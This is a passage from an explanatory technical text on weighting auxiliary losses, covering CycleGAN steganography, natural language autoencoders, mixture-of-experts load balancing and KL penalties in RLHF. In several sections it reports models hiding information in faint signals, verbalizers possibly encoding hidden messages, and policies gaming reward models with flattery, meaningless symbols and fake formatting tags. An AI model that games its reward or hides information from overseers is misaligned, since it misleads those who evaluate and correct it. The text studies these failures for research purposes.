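The full method also sometimes came close to copying its input. When Zhu and colleagues trained it with λ = 10 to turn dogs into cats, it barely changed the dogs. They suspected the generator's design, which suited changes of colour and texture better than changes of shape, so the result is weak evidence that the weight was too high.

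Other failures don't depend on λ. The generator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into sunset photographs. A consistent change of tint can look realistic, and the second generator can undo it, so it may score as well as the intended translation on both terms, in which case no choice of λ can separate the two. Zhu and colleagues added a third term that penalised a generator for altering an image that was already of the kind it was supposed to produce, which helped preserve the colours. The generator also sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, which is another change that is easy to reverse. Zhu and colleagues thought fixing this might require some labelled examples.

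### Messages hidden in maps

Zhu and colleagues noticed that CycleGAN rebuilt aerial photographs closely even though the maps in between contained much less detail, but they didn't explain how. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found the answer. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph held out of training showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the photograph rebuilt from that map had every dot in the right place. The model also rebuilt details that weren't visible in the map for nearly every other aerial photograph, and the same happened with other datasets.

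The generator had stored the missing details in variations of brightness too faint to see. Chu and colleagues made them visible by increasing the contrast around each pixel. Areas of the generated map that had looked empty contained a fine texture. The researchers processed a real map in the same way for comparison.

They then tested how the hidden message worked:

- They added random noise to the map. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to change the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.
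- Smoother noise, which varied little between neighbouring pixels, had much less effect. So most of the message was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.
- They edited a tree into a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the rebuilt photograph contained both trees.
- They searched for faint patterns that would make the second generator produce a photograph of their choice. They could find one for virtually any starting map.

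The patterns needed in the last test became fainter as training continued. The second generator was evidently becoming more sensitive to tiny changes, so it could decode the first generator's messages more easily.

This happens because many different aerial photographs correspond to the same map. A map without a hidden message therefore doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the right photograph, but the cycle loss still penalizes the model for failing to rebuild it.

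A rough calculation suggests why lowering the reconstruction weight λ might not help much. Suppose hiding a message lowers the reconstruction error by e and raises the adversarial loss by d. Hiding then gives a lower total loss whenever λ is above d/e. If e is 0.1 and d is 0.01, the threshold is λ = 0.1, a hundredth of CycleGAN's usual weight. These numbers are invented, and Chu and colleagues observed the behaviour without varying λ, so the real threshold is unknown. But d is small when the discriminator can hardly detect the message, so a weight high enough to keep the output tied to the input may also be high enough to favour hiding.

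Chu and colleagues proposed giving each map an extra channel for the leftover details, so that the generator would not have to hide them in the picture. Adding noise to the maps during training might also work, since noise destroyed the hidden messages in their tests. This noise would play a similar role to the noise in a VAE's code. But the cycle loss would still reward the generator for passing on the roof dots, so the generator might draw them visibly on the map instead.

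### Reconstruction through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the same idea to language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A language model's activations are the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The team trained one network, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in English and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description. They wanted descriptions that would help people check what a model is representing internally.

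The main objective here is the reconstruction reward, which does not require readable text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the readable English comes instead from two other parts of the training. The first is a warm start before reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer learns from text summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. The second is a KL penalty with weight β, which then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style of those summaries.

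In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden messages. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. If the exact wording had carried a hidden message, these changes should have damaged it, much as JPEG compression did with the maps. The effect of these changes on reconstruction didn't grow during training, though the quality of the writing steadily declined. They still expect that enough optimisation would eventually lead to hidden encoding.

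The text probably held up better than the maps for several reasons. Words have no equivalent of an invisible change in brightness. CycleGAN's first generator also receives exact gradients through the second one, which show how to adjust each pixel, while the verbalizer learns only from a score for each complete description. The KL penalty may help too, but these tests don't separate its effect from that of the warm start, so they don't show how low β could go before the text became a code.

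A description can also be readable but wrong. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, built a similar system, also with a KL penalty. Given an activation from a story about Alice giving away apples, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev converted 1,000 activations to text and back, the closest match to the reconstructed activation was the original 95.7% of the time. Šekrst and Geld argue that such success shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains it.

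*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, tested this by changing the warm start. One system began with Claude's normal summaries and another with summaries that Claude had been told to fill with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the first recovered 70% of the variance in the activations and the second 68%. Claude judged 99.3% of the second system's claims to be wrong, compared with about 92% of the first system's, which was up from 79% before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's larger system was considerably more accurate, especially on claims about general themes.

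The false summaries may contain a hidden code, but a simpler explanation is that they may still include enough accurate detail about the ending to help reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained on only the part about the ending recovered 67% of the variance. Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, it disappeared within 100 training steps.

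Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that more training can also make true descriptions less useful. They tested, among other things, whether a description mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem and whether it helped identify when a book was written. Both scores rose during the first 100 steps and then declined, while the reconstruction reward kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more. In the extreme case, it could repeat the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copied sentences, but their descriptions were too short to hold the whole input.

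Bazzani and Mossing also tried a second reward, in which a language model checked the descriptions, adding points for true claims and subtracting points for false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Using it only for 50 steps at the end made the claims more accurate and did little harm on most other tests.

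## Mixture-of-experts models: the load-balancing loss

Many large language models use only a small part of their network for each piece of text. An auxiliary term spreads the work across the network, but it can cause problems if its weight is too low or too high.

### How experts fall idle

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large sub-network of a language model with many small ones, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), another small network, the router, scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. This lets a model have far more parameters without doing more computation per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token (Kimi, 2026).

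The experts start out random, so the router scores some of them slightly higher by chance. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes how training magnifies these differences. The favoured experts receive more tokens and improve faster, so the router favours them even more. The others hardly improve, and the router gets little training signal about them. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that without a balancing loss, the router's gradient comes only through the experts it selected. Eventually most experts go unused, which is known as router collapse. This also slows the computation, because the experts are usually on different chips and the other chips must wait for the busiest one.

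*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces this feedback to a single equation for two experts. Even in this small model, the load can jump abruptly from balanced to unbalanced. It also shows hysteresis, meaning the load depends on its history as well as the current settings.

Unlike the robot vacuum's exploits, router collapse usually makes the model worse at its task. *OLMoE* (2024) compared training with and without a load-balancing loss. The balanced model soon predicted text better, even when the comparison excluded the balancing term. So training without that term had got stuck, and adding it helped the model reach a better solution to the task objective.

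### The loss for four experts

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simple form of the loss that became standard:

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, and the sum runs over all of them. fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i across all tokens, and α is the coefficient. The formula uses both fᵢ and Pᵢ because fᵢ is based on a count, so it changes in jumps and provides no gradient. Pᵢ changes smoothly, so training can lower the router's probabilities for the busiest experts.

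The table gives the loss for four experts, before multiplying by α, when each token goes to one expert:

| Routing | f | P | N · Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| Fully collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Collapsed, with nearly equal probabilities | 1, 0, 0, 0 | about 0.25 each | about 1 |
| Uneven, with mixed confidence | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.84 |

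With α = 0.01 and four experts, the load-balancing term adds 0.04 to the loss under full collapse and 0.01 under even routing. Collapse would lower the total loss only if it improved the language loss by more than 0.03, which is large relative to the differences in the comparisons below. With 128 experts, that threshold rises to 1.27.

But the loss also has a loophole, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. If the router gives every expert the same average probability, the loss is the same however uneven the actual loads are. A router that gives expert 1 a slightly higher probability for every token sends every token to expert 1, and the loss is still about 1.

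*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that uniform routing doesn't minimise the loss, contrary to what Fedus and colleagues wrote. In the table's last row, the router sends 70% of tokens to expert 1, assigning it a probability of only 0.26 for each, and sends the rest to the other experts with a probability of 1. This gives a lower loss than even routing. It's unclear how often trained routers end up in such states.

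### Too little weight and too much

The router can collapse if α is too small, while too large an α makes it spread tokens evenly but do little to match each one to a suitable expert. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) argues that when the router's probabilities are almost equal, a tiny change in the input can send a token to a different expert. Many experts then receive similar tokens and learn similar things.

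*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) looked at the lists of numbers that a router compares with each token, one list per expert. These lists were nearly three times as similar to each other with the load-balancing loss as with a method that doesn't use it. But the model with the loss also had a second auxiliary term, which may explain part of the difference.

Ignoring context is sometimes harmless. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity.

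In 2021, Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten. They chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the training loss. Developers of many later models copied this value, including those of OLMoE, who did not test any others.

Later sweeps often favoured smaller weights. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested weights of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0 in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. The largest weight noticeably worsened the model's predictions and the smallest ones led to collapse, so they used 0.001 as a compromise. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also settled on about 0.001, and found the worst language loss at a weight of 1. For fine-tuning on languages with little training data, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) chose 0.002 over 0 and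 the more usual 0.02. With a weight of 0, the router adapted much less to the new data.

The exact value often matters little within this range. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models and compared weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 across many designs. The choice of weight had a small effect compared with the number and size of the experts. They report that the worst setting was 0.0001 with no other balancing method, although one plot caption gives a different combination.

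A high weight can still reduce other benefits. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) steered different kinds of data towards different experts. In a model trained on four languages, this lowered the validation loss on the minority languages by 0.42%, but by only 0.18% when the load-balancing weight α was raised to 0.01.

The range of safe weights also depends on other settings. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 768 experts at 2.3 times the usual peak learning rate. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the language loss from about 2.01 to 2.45 and spread tokens less evenly across experts. At 0.5, the busiest expert received on average more than 50 times its fair share. At both 0.1 and 0.5, some experts received no tokens and the runs ended early.

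This seems to contradict the rule that the winner's auxiliary score never falls as the auxiliary weight rises, but the rule applies to the best solution, which training may not have reached. Alternatively, the balancing loss might have improved while the actual loads got worse, as in the examples with nearly equal probabilities. Jin and colleagues' results fit either explanation.

### Balance within small batches and large ones

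The effect of α also depends on which tokens the loss counts together. Large models train on many chips, and each chip processes a micro-batch of a few text sequences at a time. The micro-batches together make up one large batch, and training combines their results before updating the parameters. Most training programs used to calculate the balancing loss within each micro-batch and average the results.

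Suppose one micro-batch contains only computer code and another only poetry. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and poetry to experts 3 and 4. Within each micro-batch, two experts each process half the tokens, so the loss is 4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2 before multiplying by α. Across both micro-batches, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1. Only the micro-batch version therefore penalises this specialisation.

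Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, compared the two versions in a model with 3.4 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Sequences balanced together | α | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 8.167 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 8.154 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 8.159 |
| 512 | 0.008 | 8.038 |

Reducing the weight on the micro-batch loss improved perplexity by at most 0.013, while balancing over the large batch improved it by 0.129. Balancing over the large batch also made specialisation more visible. With micro-batch balance, no expert received more than 15% of the code or maths tokens, but with large-batch balance many received more than 20% of the maths tokens.

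A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of each expert's load, which could have explained the gain. To check this, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loads from a random sample of the large batch that had only as many tokens as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the whole batch, so the benefit came from the variety of the text.

Switching to the large batch partway through training helped less than using it throughout. In longer runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balance throughout and 7.199 with large-batch balance throughout. Switching after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching after 50,000 steps gave 7.322. Qiu and colleagues think this is because routing stabilizes early in training.

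Balancing load over a large batch can slow training, because some chips may be overloaded within a micro-batch even when the overall load is balanced. In a 43-billion-parameter model, it made each training step 5.8% slower. Adding the micro-batch loss back at 1% of the main weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Adjusting a bias instead of a loss

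Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek proposed balancing the load without an auxiliary loss. Each expert gets a bias, which starts at zero. The router adds the biases to the experts' scores and picks the experts with the highest totals, but uses the original scores to weight their outputs. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens that each expert received. It lowers the bias of every expert that received more than the average and raises the bias of every expert that received less, by a small step, usually 0.001.

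Suppose a token scores 0.62 for a busy expert and 0.60 for an idle one. Each adjustment narrows the gap by 0.002, so after 11 batches the token goes to the idle expert. A token that scores 0.90 for the busy expert and 0.60 for the idle one still goes to the busy expert. The method moves the tokens with the smallest score gaps first, and it corrects the load directly without adding a balancing gradient to the language objective.

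In a model with 3 billion parameters, the method reduced perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. The busiest expert's load fell from 52% above the average to 4% above it.

Much of the improvement in prediction probably came from balancing over a larger batch. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared three methods in a 1-billion-parameter model. The validation loss was 2.258 with an auxiliary loss calculated within each sequence, and 2.253 with either the bias method or an auxiliary loss calculated over the whole batch. Qiu and colleagues found that the bias method also had a worse perplexity when it counted loads within micro-batches (8.521) than over the large batch (8.080).

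DeepSeek-V4 still uses the bias method, along with a sequence-level loss at α = 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

In the bias method, a step size takes over most of the weight's role, and it also needs tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a step of 0.0001 corrected the load too slowly early in training, while 0.01 made the load fluctuate later. In experiments by Li, Rothermel and colleagues, the usual step of 0.001 harmed models with more than 128 experts, perhaps because it was too coarse.

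Two newer methods update the bias differently. Quantile Balancing, which Kimi K3 uses, has neither a loss weight nor a step size. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method measures how far each expert's scores in the last batch were from the selection cutoff, then sets the bias so that the right share of that batch's tokens would have passed it. Jin and colleagues' ID Balancing makes larger corrections for larger errors and adds an extra correction when an imbalance is getting worse.

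Jin and colleagues compared the methods in a model that used 3 of 768 experts for each token:

| Method | Language loss | Worst excess load | Average excess load at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss, α = 0.05 | 1.7527 | 70.8 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek's bias method | 1.7426 | 211.2 | 0.73 |
| Quantile Balancing | 1.7432 | 31.1 | 0.81 |
| ID Balancing | 1.7426 | 15.3 | 0.70 |

The highest possible excess load here is 255, so DeepSeek's method came close to total collapse in at least one layer before recovering. The three bias methods had almost the same language loss, and the auxiliary loss did worse. But Jin and colleagues did not try an α below 0.05, so a better-tuned weight might have narrowed the gap.

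Other comparisons have had mixed results on quality. *Function Over Form* (2026) found that, in a 30-billion-parameter model, a large-batch auxiliary loss did worse than the bias method on most benchmarks, especially on factual knowledge. The smaller DeepSeek-V3 tests found no difference in validation loss between the two methods. The evidence that bias methods improve balance is stronger than the evidence that they make models more capable.

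ID Balancing has two settings of its own, and the best values can change during training. When Jin and colleagues continued training a model on new data, the original settings gave the highest language loss. Freezing the biases lowered the loss but left the busiest expert with an excess load of 6 to 7. Settings 1,000 times smaller reduced the excess to about 1.4, with almost the same language loss as freezing.

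Bias methods also cannot balance each micro-batch separately, because every micro-batch shares the same biases. Neitemeier and colleagues therefore added a correction to the router's gradients, scaled by a coefficient. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the excess load within micro-batches from 5.14 to 4.15, but raised it across the large batch from 0.44 to 0.63. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 48.25% to 48.56%, though they trained only one model with each method.

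A mixture-of-experts model can collapse even when its token counts are balanced, because an expert can process its fair share of tokens while the router gives its output almost no weight. Li, Jin and colleagues describe such a collapse in a blog post on models with about 50 billion parameters. They detected it by adding up the weights on each expert's output instead of counting its tokens, and they link it to the z-loss, an auxiliary term that discourages large router scores. The z-loss damaged the last layer but helped the first layers.

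## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training on such predictions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Either reward can be wrong. The traditional safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model whose behaviour the designers already know. For each weight on the penalty, a short formula gives the behaviour that maximizes the reward minus the weighted penalty.

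### The best policy at a given weight

For one prompt, let R(y) be the reward for answer y. The reference model gives that answer with probability π_ref(y), and the model in training gives it with probability π(y). The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers, so the score to maximise is

J = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define another set of probabilities,

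G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J cancels π_ref and leaves

J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖G)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals G. The best policy is therefore G, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

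GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare any two answers a and b. Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

ln(G(a)/G(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

The two answers are equally likely when

β = (R(b) − R(a)) / ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))

This is the switching-point formula from the robot vacuum example, with ln π_ref as the auxiliary score. Only the ratio R/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

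In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and natural log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives a switching point of β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy did change its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### One good answer and two exploits

Suppose a reward model scores flattering replies slightly too high and gives its highest score to a certain string of meaningless symbols.

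| Reply | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Flattery (common exploit) | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Symbols (rare exploit) | 0.00000001 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 0.799 | 0 |

The good answer overtakes everything else at β = 0.7/ln(0.799/0.2), or about 0.5. Flattery overtakes the good answer at 0.2/ln(200) = 0.038, and the symbols overtake flattery at 0.1/ln(100,000) = 0.0087. These are the shares under the best policy:

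| β | Everything else | Good answer | Flattery | Symbols | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 33% | 0.2% | about 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 96% | 4% | about 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | about 0 | 79% | 21% | 0.002% | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | about 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.02% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 1.00 |

The average reward keeps rising as β falls, so an engineer who tuned β by reward alone would end up with a model that outputs the symbols. The good answer's share peaks at 96%, near β = 0.11.

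The change is gradual, so exploits appear well before the switching point. At β = 0.05, a fifth of the replies are already flattery. Limiting flattery to one reply per hundred good answers requires a β of about 0.29, at which 26% of replies come from the "everything else" group.

On a harder question, the reference model might find the good answer only twice in a thousand tries. As β falls, flattery then becomes more likely than the good answer at β = 0.29, but the good answer doesn't become more likely than the remaining replies until β = 0.11. No β makes the good answer the most likely reply, because it lies inside the hull, as honest cleaning did in the carpeted flat.

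Training may also never sample the rare exploit. Ten million rollouts from the reference model would have only about a 10% chance of including the symbols. At a β of 0.005, the model might therefore settle on flattery, unless partly garbled replies score well enough to lead it gradually towards the symbols.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used KL weights from 0.005 to 0.1 for four small models. In the example, a good answer, flattery or gibberish can win depending on the weight chosen within that range. The paper's rewards were on a different scale, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a weight that suits one model and reward can be far off for another.

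### Why models settle on one kind of answer

GX-Chen and colleagues studied a different failure, called mode collapse, in which all the high-reward answers are good but the model gives only one kind. They argue that mode collapse is often the optimal solution to the objective, so even perfect training would produce it.

A small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a KL weight of β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus has the same problem.

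*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the model can still collapse in practice, because a probability above zero can be as negligible as 10⁻⁴³.

The other cause applies when two answers earn equal rewards, as often happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward difference in the log-odds formula is then zero, so β doesn't affect the relative odds of the two answers. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the best policy does too, at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't shift the balance toward the rarer method.

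GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding either choice equally. Across a range of weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The formula predicts less collapse than this, since the best policy would keep the original odds. *Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) may explain the difference. It shows that without a KL penalty, GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, reinforces whichever correct method is already most common until that method crowds out the others. A weak penalty may do little to stop this. So the collapse probably comes partly from the objective and partly from the path training takes.

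The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose changes the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the answer z that the reference model finds most likely among those above a reward threshold. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

R(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

which is exactly what it needs to become as likely as z. In the number task, many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still kept to the required format. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 with a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also gave slightly more distinct answers, although a measure of how much their meanings varied did not improve. In drug design, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds.

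MARA depends on high-reward answers being good. In the flattery example, with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.05, the good answer, the flattery and the symbols would each make up a third of the replies under MARA. Without MARA, the good answer makes up 79% of them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the reward term, and divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Outcomes then become likely in proportion to their rewards, so the KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse. This method has the same weakness when the reward is flawed. Without a KL penalty, the good answer in the example would have a 27% probability.

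Researchers disagree about how much the type of KL matters. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained model's answers, while the "forward" KL averages over the reference model's. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the reverse KL's tendency to settle on one peak, and *The Choice of Divergence* also recommends alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency arises when a model is too simple to represent several peaks. A language model can represent them, and in their simulations both types led to varied answers at some weights and to collapse at others.

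Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to the KL weight β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. In their experiments on competition maths, runs with a KL penalty eventually suffered the same sudden loss of accuracy as runs without one. They attribute the loss to the model losing access to other ways of solving problems. Prompting the model with several solution methods and balancing how fast it learned each one raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over other training methods.

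### When the checker makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues mainly studied checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In their analysis without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero if the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Checker errors slow this fall but don't change where it ends. If the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers rises towards 100%. If it is equally likely to accept either, training has no consistent direction.

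In an experiment on Python programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 13% of the test problems before training. Training with a perfect checker raised its accuracy to 20.8%. With a checker that accepted half of all answers, right or wrong, accuracy ended at 13.4%. With a checker that accepted 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, it fell to 0.16%.

A KL penalty replaces this abrupt change with an intermediate balance. In the analysis, it pulls the model back towards the reference model's error rate, and the two forces balance at exactly one point for any β above zero.

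The log-odds formula gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and the checker accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The average rewards are then 0.5 and 0.6. The best policy is wrong 52% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 0.05. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group of rollouts, so its balance points differ.)

With a misleading checker, the balance between reward and the KL penalty always leaves the model worse than it started. A larger β limits the harm but can't turn it into an improvement. Rad and colleagues ran all their experiments at β = 0, so this part of the analysis remains untested.

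### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of a policy exploiting a reward model come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a true score to compare with the reward model's, but human ratings were too expensive. They instead used a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and scored its answers with the gold one.

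The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The peak is at ln d = a/b − 1, and the score returns to its starting value at ln d = a/b. Whatever the constants are, the whole gain has gone by the time the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores.

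Gao and colleagues tried several weights β on the KL penalty and found that it did not help much. Whichever β they used, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. They warned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings, but set β to zero in all their other experiments.

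Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO. These methods learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimize.

Later results on the penalty are more favourable, at least where the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on school maths problems. The reward came either from a program or from a small language model acting as judge. These are the accuracies on test problems:

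| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model scored 37.5% before training, and training it on the judge's scores without a KL penalty almost destroyed its ability. Models learned to fool the judge with piles of brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of this damage, but it lowered accuracy when a program did the checking instead of the judge.

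The gradient penalty discourages solutions where a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be solutions of this kind. They note that a flawed reward could also have an exploit where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and that their method might favour it.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried regularly resetting the reference model to the current model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) again, so the optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single weight of β/i. In the flattery example, three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to β = 0.033, which is low enough for the optimum to favour flattery. But when they trained a model to summarise posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 78% of comparisons with resets, against 62% with an ordinary KL penalty, and no single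 β did as well as resetting. They think the longer training led to flatter solutions where the reward model was more accurate. The formula for the optimum cannot predict this improvement because it does not account for the path training takes.

Many recent large RLVR runs omit the KL penalty, partly because good reasoning can require moving far from the reference model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits how far a flawed reward can push the model but doesn't fix the flaw. The paper favors correcting the reward instead.

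### Errors with heavy tails

In the flattery example, a large enough β always suppresses the exploits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the reward has no upper limit. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, that chance might be 1/t³ for a heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for a light one.

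Suppose a model changes only a small share of its replies, so that 10/t of them have rewards above t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence it costs depends on the tail:

| t | Share of replies above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward and incur almost no KL penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme replies. It can gain 1,000 or a million in the same way, so J has no maximum at any β, and Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite. If the extreme rewards are errors, the model is no more useful than before, because nearly all of its replies are unchanged.

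Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit.

Tests of two open reward models showed mostly light tails. A search for text that would get an extreme score from one of them, Starling 7B, also had little success. Using the best text found in 1% of replies would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so this weakness does not seem to affect these models much.

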